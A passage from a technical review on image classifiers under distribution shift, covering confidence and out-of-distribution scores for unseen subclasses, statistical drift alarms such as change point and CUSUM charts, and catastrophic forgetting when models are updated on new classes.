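This supports the view that variety itself reduces overconfidence, but the effect is smaller than the correlation might suggest. Su and colleagues draw a curve through the 25 superclasses in which the gap falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of subclasses. Under that rule, going from one subclass to four would halve the gap to about 15 points, but it fell by only a quarter. Part of the reason may be that five superclasses, including big cats and fungi, have fewer than four training subclasses in ImageNet-25, so the later steps probably changed little or nothing for them.

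### Do other confidence scores do better?

Su and colleagues measured failure detection only with ordinary confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) had already compared about a dozen scores under several kinds of shift, including unseen subclasses, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They objected that researchers who propose such scores test them either on ordinary test images or on unknown classes, and ignore the shifts in between.

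Jaeger and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test is a milder version of the split that Su and colleagues used. They discarded the superclass "vehicles 2" because it overlaps with "vehicles 1", and held out one random subclass from each of the other 19. The remaining four subclasses in each superclass provide 19 × 4 × 500 = 38,000 training images. All 600 images of each held-out subclass, from both the official training and test files, went into the test set, for a total of 19 × 600 = 11,400. They also ran a test on Entity-13 from BREEDS. Only these two of their four "sub-class shift" tests involve unseen subclasses as defined here. The other two use images from new hospitals and new wildlife cameras.

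The table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for three scores on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Lower is better.

| Score | Ordinary test images | Image corruption | Unseen subclasses | Unknown classes (from CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 14.2 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 238 |
| Largest logit | 23.5 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 226 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 83.4 | 158 | 219 |

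The Mahalanobis distance was the best score on these unknown classes and the worst on unseen subclasses, where its AURC was more than twice that of plain confidence. Some of this difference may come from the networks, because Jaeger and colleagues chose the learning rate and dropout setting separately for each score. But later results from Su and colleagues agree with it, so a score that rejects unknown classes well won't necessarily work well on unseen subclasses. The columns shouldn't be compared with each other, because the classifier had 19 superclass labels for unseen subclasses and all 100 class labels in the other columns.

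With a convolutional network, plain confidence scored 230 on unseen subclasses (lower is better). Averaging the output over 50 passes, with random parts of the network switched off each time, improved this to 217. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability the classifier gives the correct label, scored 232. Deep Gamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain, did worst at 376. On Entity-13, plain confidence scored 175 and the best method scored 167. No method tested was clearly better than plain confidence over the whole range of shifts.

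This convolutional network scored 230, against 363 for Su and colleagues' ResNet-18 on the same scale, where lower is better. The lower score makes sense, since Jaeger and colleagues trained on four subclasses per superclass instead of three and removed the most arbitrary group. The networks also differ, so we can't tell from these scores how much each change contributed. The transformer's 70.0 looks much better still, but it was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes several kinds of shark. If the held-out subclasses included sharks, the transformer had already seen sharks in pretraining, even though those subclasses were absent from the last stage of training.

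Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can distort any test that ranks predictions by confidence. A very confident network produces many probabilities that round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On ordinary test images from Entity-13, the transformer's AUROC for failure detection was 0.94 with 64-bit numbers, 0.89 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.73 with 16-bit numbers. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or applying a suitable temperature before converting the network's outputs to probabilities.

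*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) extends this comparison to 22 scores, including several newer ones. One of its training sets, "SuperCIFAR-100", is CIFAR-100 labelled with its 20 superclasses, but the paper does not report a test on held-out subclasses. The images introduced after training come from other collections, such as house numbers, textures and scenes, so most belong to unknown classes. This leaves open whether the newer scores would work better on an unseen subclass such as shark.

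The results suggest that no score is best in every case. Scores based on the output probabilities were best at finding errors on ordinary test images, as in the earlier study. For images from other collections, the best score depended on the network and on how similar the images were to the training set. With convolutional networks, scores based on the logits did well on the most similar collections, and scores based on distances between features became more competitive as similarity fell. With pretrained transformers, the best scores often measured the error in reconstructing an image's features from a few main directions in the training features.

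Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, in which a well-trained network maps all training images with the same label to nearly the same point. Their convolutional networks showed it much more strongly than their transformers. Neural collapse fits Su and colleagues' explanation of why the Mahalanobis distance fails, because training with superclass labels pulls together all images of "fish", not just those of "ray". Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that a newer version of the distance, which first scales all feature vectors to the same length, beat the original in 93% of comparisons on one convolutional network. Su and colleagues tested only the original, so their result of 0.45 may understate how well distances between features can perform.

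### Training on the hierarchy

Another approach is to teach the network more of the hierarchy, in the hope that it relies less on details of particular subclasses. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021) trains a ResNet-18 with one output for each level of the hierarchy down to the superclass. If the superclass is "dog", the outputs for a picture of a dog should be, in order, "mammal", "carnivore" and "dog", and the network never receives the breed label.

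The outputs depend on one another during training. If the first output is wrong, the training error of the later ones is multiplied by zero for that image, so they learn nothing from it in that step. The later outputs therefore learn only from images that the network has already placed correctly at the broader levels. Mukherjee and colleagues compared this with an ordinary ResNet-18 and with Branch-CNN, an earlier method that uses the same extra labels but trains all outputs on every image. These are the accuracies on unseen subclasses:

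| Benchmark | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Branch-CNN | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 57.0% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| Non-living-26 | 42.1% | 42.3% | 42.9% |
| Entity-30 | 49.6% | not tested | 50.3% |

The gain of 3.5 points on Living-17 is an average over five runs, and about half of it comes from the extra labels alone. The gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points on the other two benchmarks, each averaged over three runs, are smaller than the margins of error Santurkar and colleagues give for accuracies on these tasks, so it's hard to tell whether they are real. On Non-living-26 the method also lost 0.9 points on the training subclasses. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a deep hierarchy leaves too few images for the last output, because each level filters some out.

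They also tested the Living-17 networks on two other sets of later subclasses, which partly overlap with the first. The ordinary network's accuracy was 57.0, 53.5 and 53.0% on the three sets, so the choice of later subclasses alone changed it by up to 4 points. Conditional training was better on all three, by 3.5, 3.1 and 2.6 points. This consistency makes the Living-17 gain more convincing, and the 4-point spread gives some idea of the uncertainty in results from a single split, such as those of Su and colleagues.

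Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that the method makes the remaining mistakes less serious, but on Living-17 those mistakes were only about 3% closer to the correct label than the ordinary network's. They measure seriousness by counting the steps in the hierarchy between the predicted label and the correct one, so confusing a dog with a cat counts for less than confusing it with a snake. The average was about 11% lower than for the ordinary network, but it includes correct predictions as zero steps, so most of the drop came from an 8% fall in the number of errors.

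Mukherjee and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so the effect of conditional training on calibration is unknown. In Su and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an ECE of 25.0 points on the unseen subclasses of Living-17, nearly all of it from overconfidence. If conditional training added 3.5 points of accuracy and left confidence unchanged, that ECE would fall by about a seventh.

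## Can a system tell that an unknown class has arrived?

A classifier of vehicles and animals has no correct label for a chair, so it should reject the image. The usual method computes a score that should be higher for unfamiliar images and rejects every image above a threshold. Su and colleagues found that such scores detect unseen subclasses only weakly. An unknown class might be easier to detect, because training does not push a chair's features toward those of vehicles or animals. If single images remain too hard to judge, a monitor can compare many images at once and raise an alarm when their scores change as a group.

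### Scores for a single image

Most comparisons use some of the following five scores, which include the three that Su and colleagues tried. Here $z_k$ is the logit for label k, and f is the list of features that the network computes just before the logits.

- Confidence, which many papers call maximum softmax probability (MSP), is suspicious when it is low.
- The maximum logit is $\max_k z_k$. Again, a low value is suspicious.
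- Energy is $-\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$. A high value is suspicious.
- The Mahalanobis distance is $\min_c (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$, where $\mu_c$ is the average feature list of training class c, and Σ describes how widely the training features spread around those averages in each direction. A high value is suspicious.
- The nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from f to the features of the closest few training images. A high value is suspicious.

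Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, define all of these except the maximum logit, although their energy formula lacks the minus sign.

Suppose one image has logits of 8 for "vehicle" and 6 for "animal", and another has logits of 3 and 1. Both have a confidence of 0.88, because confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are −8.13 and −3.13, so the second image is less familiar by this measure. A difference of two units from the average contributes (2/0.5)² = 16 to the Mahalanobis distance in a direction where the training features have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only (2/2)² = 1 where the standard deviation is 2.

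The size of the logits is informative because it depends partly on the length (norm) of the feature vector. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that networks tend to produce longer feature vectors for images of training classes than for other images. They think this is why energy and the maximum logit did best overall in their tests.

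Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, looked at length separately from direction. Leaving out a constant, each logit is a product,

$$z_k = \|f\| \, \|w_k\| \cos \phi_k,$$

where $w_k$ holds the last layer's weights for label k and $\phi_k$ is the angle between f and $w_k$. One of their scores is the length ‖f‖. The other uses the angles, and compares the best label's value of $\|w_k\|\cos\phi_k$ with the average over all labels. They modified a network to make both parts more sensitive and trained it on CIFAR-100. The angle score then detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.797, against 0.607 for length. For photographs of house numbers, which differ in style as well as in class, length did better (0.932 against 0.887). Length therefore seems to respond more to an unusual appearance, and the angles more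 to a new class photographed in the familiar way.

### Close and distant unknown classes

A classifier trained on trucks should reject a sunflower as unknown more easily than a pickup truck. Tian and colleagues tested this by ranking the CIFAR-100 classes by their similarity to the ten CIFAR-10 classes and dividing the ranking into ten groups. They call the difference from the CIFAR-10 classes "concept shift", although no image's correct label changes. They measured similarity with GloVe, which represents each word by 300 numbers computed from the words that occur near it in Wikipedia and news text. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well several scores detected each group. AUROC was higher for groups less similar to CIFAR-10.

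All ten groups come from the same collection and have the same resolution, so image style is unlikely to explain the trend. But the ordering is rough, because GloVe measures how people use words, not what objects look like. "Mouse" and "ray" are both CIFAR-100 animals, but many texts containing these words are about computers or light. Some of the closest classes, such as pickup truck, may not be unknown if one reads the label "truck" broadly.

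Tian and colleagues also compared whole datasets, using an unmodified network called Wide-ResNet. These are AUROCs for detecting the later images, averaged over five runs:

| Training set | Later images | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.889 | 0.888 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.937 | 0.944 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.667 |
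| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.774 | 0.795 | 0.936 |

The Mahalanobis distance was by far the best score for house numbers and the worst for the closer classes. With training on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.936 for house numbers but 0.667 for CIFAR-10 images. Confidence, with the same training, had an AUROC about 3 points lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, so "far" images are not easier for every score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's 2025 comparison of 22 scores also found that the best score depends on similarity, which suggests that this still holds for newer methods.

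Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, graded unknown classes on a larger scale. They point out that in many tests it is unclear how the new images differ from the training images. For a model trained on cats and dogs, birds are a new kind of object, while random noise is a different kind of data. Their benchmark is for networks trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and takes its unknown classes from the larger ImageNet-21K. They used the WordNet hierarchy to measure how similar these were to the training classes, then put distant classes in an "easy" set and close ones in a "hard" set. The benchmark also has easy and hard sets for narrower subjects, such as bird species.

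Wang and colleagues ran these tests with a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit, again averaging five runs:

| Subject | AUROC, easy unknown classes | AUROC, hard unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.751 |
| Birds | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Cars | 0.940 | 0.822 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 | 0.826 |

AUROC was between 5 and 12 points lower on the hard classes than on the easy ones, while the choice among confidence, maximum logit and energy changed the ImageNet results by about half a point at most. Two papers that report AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 may therefore have used equally good methods on different classes. The gap between easy and hard classes might be wider if they were divided by appearance, because WordNet is an imperfect guide to what classes look like (it groups umbrellas with roofs).

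The labels in the bird test are species, so the system should reject a new species. If the only label were "bird", the system should instead accept it. A rejection score does not indicate which of these the operator wants.

### Training changes that help on one test and not another

Outlier Exposure trains the network on extra, miscellaneous images and teaches it to give every label equal probability on those images. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and six other image collections, such as textures and scenes, as the unknown ones. Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC of confidence from 0.934 to 0.986, close to the perfect score of 1.

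The method did much worse on the larger tests. With photographs of places as the extra images, AUROC rose from 0.803 to 0.824 on the easy ImageNet classes but fell from 0.883 to 0.792 on the easy bird classes. With a large collection of web photographs instead, results were worse on every easy and hard set. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success largely to overlap between the extra images and the test images. A developer who doesn't know which classes will arrive can't arrange such an overlap, so the CIFAR-10 figures probably overstate how well the method would work in deployment.

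Mixup, a common training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, lowered the average AUROC of the energy score on the six other collections from 0.945 to 0.835. On four tests that withheld classes or borrowed them from a similar dataset, the average hardly changed (0.903 without mixup and 0.906 with it). Accuracy on the training classes was also about the same. A change in the training recipe can therefore weaken the detection of images from other collections without affecting the detection of withheld classes much, so a result on one kind of test doesn't necessarily carry over to the other.

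### Pretrained networks and the price of rejection

Bhatti and colleagues tested pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, with six classes as training classes and four as unknown ones. They froze each network and trained only a new last layer on the six classes. Two of the networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, had learned from ImageNet labels. The third was CLIP, which learned from images with captions. These are the AUROCs:

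| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.601 | 0.657 | 0.845 |
| Energy | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.875 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.481 | 0.491 | 0.877 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.880 |

CLIP did much better with every score, but its training images probably included many of the classes treated as unknown here, such as horses and ships. The result therefore doesn't show how CLIP handles classes that are new to it. For the two ImageNet networks, both distance scores performed close to chance. In Su and colleagues' experiment, pretraining on ImageNet had raised detection with the Mahalanobis distance well above chance, so such pretraining doesn't always bring this benefit.

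Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, and it reached 0.918 with plain confidence on a CIFAR-10 test that also had six known and four unknown classes. The frozen ResNet-50, though newer and larger, scored more than 30 points lower. The two studies may have divided the classes differently, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. A likely reason is that Bhatti and colleagues never adjusted the frozen features to CIFAR-10's tiny images.

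AUROC also does not show how many images of known classes a system would reject in order to catch most of the unknown ones. Bhatti and colleagues report this share with the threshold set to catch 95% of images from unknown classes. With CLIP, it was 38% for energy and 52% for the Mahalanobis distance, even though their AUROCs were almost the same. With ResNet-50 and energy, it was 85%.

Even the best of these figures implies many false rejections when unknown classes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images show unknown classes. A system that catches 95% of them and wrongly rejects 37.6% of the rest will reject 95 unknown images and about 3,720 known ones, so only one rejected image in 40 is unknown. An operator may find an alarm about the stream as a whole more useful than decisions about single images.

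### How many images does an alarm need?

The simplest alarm compares the average score of recent images with the average for training classes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score for single images, and let new classes shift its mean by δ. If they make up a fraction π of the stream, the overall mean shifts by only πδ. (When all classes are the same size, π is 1 minus the class overlap.) The average of n images has a standard error of σ/√n. For the shift to equal z standard errors, πδ must equal zσ/√n, and therefore

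$$n = \left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\pi\,\delta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose z = 3, σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. This δ is slightly less than the 12-point fall in confidence that Su and colleagues measured on unseen subclasses of CIFAR-100.

| Share of new classes, π | Images needed | New-class images among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.1 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 144 | 72 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 |

Halving the share of images that come from new classes quadruples the number of images needed to detect the change. It also doubles the number of new-class images that pass through in that time, so a rarer class causes more errors before the alarm.

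The formula depends on δ only through the ratio δ/σ, which can be converted to a single-image AUROC if the scores for old and new classes both follow a bell curve with the same spread. A ratio of 0.5 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. With an AUROC of 0.75, as on the hard ImageNet classes, the ratio would be 0.95 and the window at π = 0.1 would shrink from 3,600 images to about 990. A score that is too weak for rejecting single images can therefore still be used to raise an alarm over a window of images.

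The calculation simplifies several things:

- At exactly this n, the average lands on the threshold, and random variation puts it on the wrong side half of the time. For a 90% chance of an alarm, z has to be 4.28 instead of 3, which raises 3,600 to about 7,300.
- It treats the normal average as known. If this comes from only n earlier images, it is just as uncertain as the new average, and n doubles.
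- It assumes that images are independent. A hundred video frames of one chair are closer to one observation than to a hundred.
- It assumes that the new classes change the mean and not the spread, and that their share is constant throughout the window.
- It allows for only one test. A monitor that tests again after every image gets many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Alarms that work without labels

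Repeating a drift test as data arrive makes a false alarm more likely. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* with 100 random numbers from a distribution that never changed. They tested whether the mean had moved after the first 20 numbers, then after 21, and so on up to 100. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but in 23% of 10,000 repetitions at least one of the 81 tests raised one. If the tests had shared no data, the figure would have been 98%.

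Their solution is a change point model, a method from industrial quality control. After each new image, it does the following:

1. It divides the scores so far into "before" and "after" at every possible position.
2. It measures how much the two groups differ at each position and keeps the largest difference.
3. It raises an alarm if this difference exceeds a limit. The limit changes as the stream gets longer, which keeps the risk of a false alarm under control.

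The position with the largest difference is also an estimate of when the change happened.

Ackerman and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. They trained a simple classifier on nine digits and used its confidence as the score, so the monitor needed no true labels. Each stream had 1,000 images of the nine training digits, followed by 1,000 that included the held-out digit. In some streams, the held-out digit immediately made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the images. In others, its share grew by 5 percentage points per batch of 20 images, or more slowly, and in two cases it disappeared after 15 batches. They repeated each version 50 times for each of eight digits.

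One version of the monitor used Student's t-test, which compares the means of the two groups. It raised false alarms in about 10% of streams, twice the intended 5%. Another version used the Cramér–von Mises test, which compares the whole distributions, and its false alarm rate was close to 5%. The difference may arise because the t-test assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and confidences usually aren't distributed that way. Two monitors that simply repeated an ordinary t-test had far higher false alarm rates.

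The change point monitors missed few changes. The hardest cases were those where the new digit had a constant share of 25% or a temporary share of 50%. Delays were shortest when the new digit took over completely and longest when it arrived gradually, as the window formula predicts.

Anyone copying the set-up should be careful with the 5%. The paper describes it as the chance of a false alarm at each step, which would mean about one false alarm every 20 images. The reported results fit a 5% chance over the whole 1,000 images before the change, or about 1 in 20,000 per image. Even at that lower rate, a camera that takes 20,000 pictures a day would raise about one false alarm a day.

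Comparing distributions can also detect changes that leave the mean the same. The classifier was sometimes more confident on the held-out digit than on the training digits, so unfamiliar images can lie at both ends of the confidence scale, and their effects on the mean may cancel out. After an alarm, Ackerman and colleagues compared distributions to choose up to ten suspicious images for a person to inspect, taking them from the ranges of confidence that had become unusually common. In many of their settings, at least 60% of the chosen images showed the new digit. Even a much lower share would have been useful, since a person can recognise a new digit at a glance.

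The main limit of this monitor is that it responds only to changes in confidence. A network that gives chairs the same range of confidence as vehicles will never trigger it. A change in lighting can also cause a false alarm by lowering confidence, even if accuracy stays the same.

Features can get around the first problem because they can change even when confidence doesn't. In *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) averaged a network's features over batches of 16 images and measured how far each average was from the training average. They applied the Cramér–von Mises version of the change point model to these distances. They tested 15 pairs of old and new classes, such as animals followed by plants, and the change began at batch 60.

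When the new class replaced the old one at once, the monitor needed 6 to 8 batches, or about 100 to 130 images, for every pair. The delay hardly depended on the classes, which is odd because plants and tools differ from animals in very different ways. This is probably because the Cramér–von Mises test uses only the order of the values. A batch far outside the normal range counts no more than one just outside it, so the monitor needs several unusual batches however strange the images are. Smaller batches might have allowed an earlier alarm.

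When the new class arrived gradually over 21 batches, the average delay was 18 to 20 batches, depending on the distance measure. By then the new class made up roughly 90% of the incoming images. Repeating an uncorrected test on a sliding window was faster, at 13 to 14 batches, but it raised false alarms for several pairs. The change point model raised none in these gradual streams, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The 15 streams had fewer than 900 batches in total before the change, so a monitor with a false alarm every few thousand batches would probably have raised none either.

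*Conformal changepoint localization* (2026), in which beavers replace bears at image 400, locates a change in a stream that has already finished. It considers every position as a possible changepoint. If the change happened there, shuffling the earlier images among themselves would make no statistical difference, and neither would shuffling the later ones. The method tests both conditions by ranking scores from the classifier's outputs, and keeps the positions that pass. This set contains the true changepoint with a chosen probability, provided that there was only one change.

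This method needs the complete stream, so it has no detection delay and can't replace an alarm. It is useful afterward, when an operator has to decide which predictions to recheck. To recheck every prediction since the change, the operator would start at the earliest position in the set, which was image 387 for the classifier trained for only 5 epochs.

### An alarm that needs the true labels

None of these monitors measures whether the classifier has become less reliable, because that requires true labels. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares predicted probabilities with the images' true labels. It is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in a process.

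The chart compares two explanations of each result. According to the first, the classifier's probability p for "vehicle" is correct. According to the second, the correct probability is a distorted version,

$$g(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}},$$

where δ (unrelated to the shift in the window formula) moves all probabilities up or down, and γ makes them more or less extreme. The user chooses the distortion that would be important to detect. With δ = 1 and γ = 1/2, for instance, the chart looks for overconfidence, and a predicted 0.9 becomes 0.75.

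After each image, the chart takes the logarithm of how much better the second explanation fits the result, $W_t$, and adds it to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

If the classifier predicts "vehicle" with a probability of 0.9 and the image shows a vehicle, then $W_t$ = ln(0.75/0.9) = −0.18. If the image shows an animal, $W_t$ = ln(0.25/0.1) = +0.92. When nine in ten such predictions are right, the total tends to fall by 0.07 per image and so stays near zero. When only six in ten are right, it rises by an average of 0.26 per image until it crosses the alarm limit.

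Franck and colleagues find the limit by simulating thousands of streams in which the predicted probabilities are correct. At each moment, they take the simulated streams that haven't already crossed an earlier limit and set the new limit at the value that only a small fraction α of their totals exceed.

They illustrate the chart with the vehicles and animals of CIFAR-10, imagining a nature reserve that uses cameras to look for illicit vehicles. They left airplanes and birds out of both the training data and the 2,500 images used to correct the network's probabilities. Both classes enter the monitored stream at image 3,501. The correction was large even for a network trained on all ten classes. The fitted values, δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, turn an output of 0.99 into a probability of just 0.66. Without the correction, the chart would respond to the network's ordinary overconfidence long before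 any new subclass arrived.

Franck and colleagues' simulations, which use random probabilities instead of images, give an idea of the delay before the chart detects a change. With α = 0.005, false alarms should occur about once in 200 steps, and in the simulations they occurred on average once in 205 to 234 steps. When the probabilities became too extreme by the amount in the example (γ = 1/2) and images arrived one at a time, the chart needed 28 images on average to detect the change. Over all the distortions they tried, the average delay was 14 to 43 steps, though some steps contained several images.

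These delays are short compared with the window calculation, but the conditions favoured fast detection. The distortion affected every prediction, and the test allowed one false alarm in 200 images, which would be far too many for most cameras. For the CIFAR-10 stream, Franck and colleagues used α = 0.00001, or about one false alarm in 100,000 images, which requires a higher limit and therefore a longer wait.

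A small share of new images might not move the chart at all. Suppose the classifier gives every prediction a probability of 0.9 and is right on 90% of images from training classes and 60% of images from new subclasses. With γ = 1/2, the total rises on average only if fewer than 83% of all predictions are right, which requires new subclasses to make up at least 22% of the stream. Detecting a smaller share would require a milder distortion, such as γ = 0.8.

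The larger drawback is that this monitor needs labels. If a ranger at the reserve checks one picture in twenty, the cameras take 560 pictures for every 28 that are labelled, and more if checking is delayed. The advantage is that an alarm means the probabilities have become unreliable, whereas a label-free monitor can raise an alarm just because it has started to rain.

The chart is better suited to detecting unseen subclasses than unknown classes. A ranger who labels a picture of a chair will notice immediately that neither "vehicle" nor "animal" fits, so no statistics are needed. But an airplane is labelled "vehicle" like any other vehicle, so someone who records only that label could check hundreds of pictures without realising that the classifier was never trained on airplanes.

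## What happens when the classifier is updated on the later classes?

Once an operator has labelled some ships and deer, they can update the classifier. The quickest update is fine-tuning, which continues training from the current weights on only the new images. This usually makes the classifier better at recognizing ships and worse at recognizing airplanes. The drop in accuracy on earlier classes is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is large, and continual learning is the field that studies it. Retraining on all the old and new images avoids most of the problem, but training takes longer and the operator must have kept the old images.

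### Measuring gain and forgetting

Suppose a classifier trains on several groups of classes, one after another. Each group is a "task". Let $A_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on test images of task j after training on task i. The gain from training on task j is

$$G_j = A_{j,j} - A_{j-1,j}.$$

For forgetting, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, use a standard definition. It compares the best accuracy the classifier ever had on task j, from the moment it learned that task, with the accuracy after the last task N:

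$$F_j = \max_{k \ge j} A_{k,j} - A_{N,j}$$

They average this over all tasks except the last, which the classifier has had no time to forget. In an invented example, three tasks have the same 20 superclass labels but different subclasses.

| After training on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| task 1 | 85% | 45% | 44% |
| task 2 | 65% | 83% | 48% |
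| task 3 | 60% | 70% | 84% |

The gains on tasks 2 and 3 are 83 − 45 = 38 points and 84 − 48 = 36 points. Forgetting is 85 − 60 = 25 points for task 1 and 83 − 70 = 13 points for task 2, an average of 19 points. The final average accuracy, the mean of the bottom row, is 71.3%.

The numbers above the diagonal (45, 44 and 48%) are accuracies on unseen subclasses, which is what tests of frozen classifiers measure. If every class had its own label, these entries would be zero and the gain on each task would equal its accuracy. A classifier that reaches 83% accuracy on a task would therefore gain 83 points in that design, but only 38 points in this one if it started at 45%.

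Forgetting is a poor measure on its own, since a classifier that never updates forgets nothing. The formula also can't go below zero, because the maximum includes the final accuracy. If later training improves an earlier task, the improvement counts as zero forgetting. Ashrafee and colleagues describe the measure as the difference from the accuracy "immediately after learning" the task, but the formula uses the maximum accuracy. For a task that goes from 85% to 88% and then to 80%, the formula gives 8 points and the description gives 5.

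Whether an update is worth making depends on what the classifier receives afterwards. If a share o of the images comes from earlier classes and the rest from later ones, the update changes overall accuracy by

$$(1-o) \times \text{gain} - o \times \text{loss}.$$

In the example, training on task 2 raises accuracy on its classes by 38 points and lowers accuracy on task 1's classes by 20. The update raises overall accuracy as long as o is below 38/58, or about 0.66. When o is 0.9, meaning nine in ten images come from the earlier classes, the update lowers overall accuracy by 14 points.

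### The same labels with new subclasses

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a CIFAR-100 test in which the labels stay the same and the subclasses change. In one version with five superclasses, the network first learns from one subclass of each and then from another:

| Superclass | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| aquatic mammals | dolphin | whale |
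| fruit and vegetables | apple | orange |
| household electrical devices | lamp | television |
| trees | maple | willow |
| vehicles 1 | bicycle | motorcycle |

The class overlap between the two tasks is 0. Many continual learning experiments give the network a separate output layer for each task and specify which one to use. That isn't possible here, because a deployed classifier has no information about whether an image belongs to the "dolphin" period or the "whale" period. It has one set of outputs, and training on the second task can overwrite what it learned from the first.

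Accuracy on the first task fell during training on the second in all three types of network tested. To find where in the network this happens, the researchers compared each layer's output before and after the second task using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1. The layers nearest the image changed little and the layers nearest the output changed a lot. When they froze the lowest layers during the second task, the network learned the new subclasses about as well as it did without freezing, so those layers did not need to change.

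They did further tests on CIFAR-10, where the network learned five classes and then the other five, this time with a separate output layer for each group. After the second task, putting the highest layers back to their earlier weights restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while doing the same to the lowest layers helped much less. In another test, they kept the network as it was after forgetting, but fitted a new linear classifier to the activity of its internal layers:

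| Accuracy on the first five classes | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| After it, with a new linear classifier | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| New linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The new classifier recovered between 83 and 96% of the lost accuracy. The last row shows that not just any large set of internal values would have done as well. Most of the network's information about the first five classes was still there, but the top of the network no longer used it. Santurkar and colleagues found something similar on BREEDS, where retraining the last layer recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on new subclasses. Both repairs require labelled images. To recover from forgetting, the operator needs images of the old classes, which is a problem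 if the network was fine-tuned because nobody had kept them.

Two common ways of preventing forgetting turned out to work on the same layers. A replay buffer stores some old images and mixes them into later training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no images, but adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

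Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of a weight, $F_i$ (unrelated to the forgetting score) estimates how important it was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As Ramasesh and colleagues increased the penalty or the amount of replay, the higher layers changed less and forgetting decreased. Making the network wider had almost no effect on forgetting over a tenfold range of sizes, although wider networks were more accurate on both tasks.

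Forgetting can also be temporary. When a network returned to its first five CIFAR-10 classes after training on the other five, its accuracy on them recovered quickly and ended up higher than that of a network trained on the first five for all 270 epochs. This effect was clearest for ResNet. An operator whose deer return every autumn may therefore need only a short retraining each year.

### Why bears suffer when raccoons arrive

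In a second CIFAR-100 experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on six superclasses: electrical devices, food containers, large carnivores (bear and leopard), "vehicles 2" (lawn mower and rocket), medium-sized mammals (fox and porcupine) and small mammals (hamster and mouse). They then changed the subclasses of only two, replacing the medium-sized mammals with possum and raccoon and the small mammals with shrew and squirrel. Of the four superclasses that kept their subclasses, performance fell most on large carnivores.

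They explain this with a simplified network in which only the last layer changes during the second task. Let g(x) be the list of features for an image x. One training step on new images x′ then changes the logits of an old image x by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x,x') \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\, g_\mu(x').$$

η is the learning rate, and the derivative of the training error L is large when the network is wrong about x′ and close to zero when it is right. The change is therefore a product of two things, the overlap between the features of the old and new images and the size of the error on the new ones.

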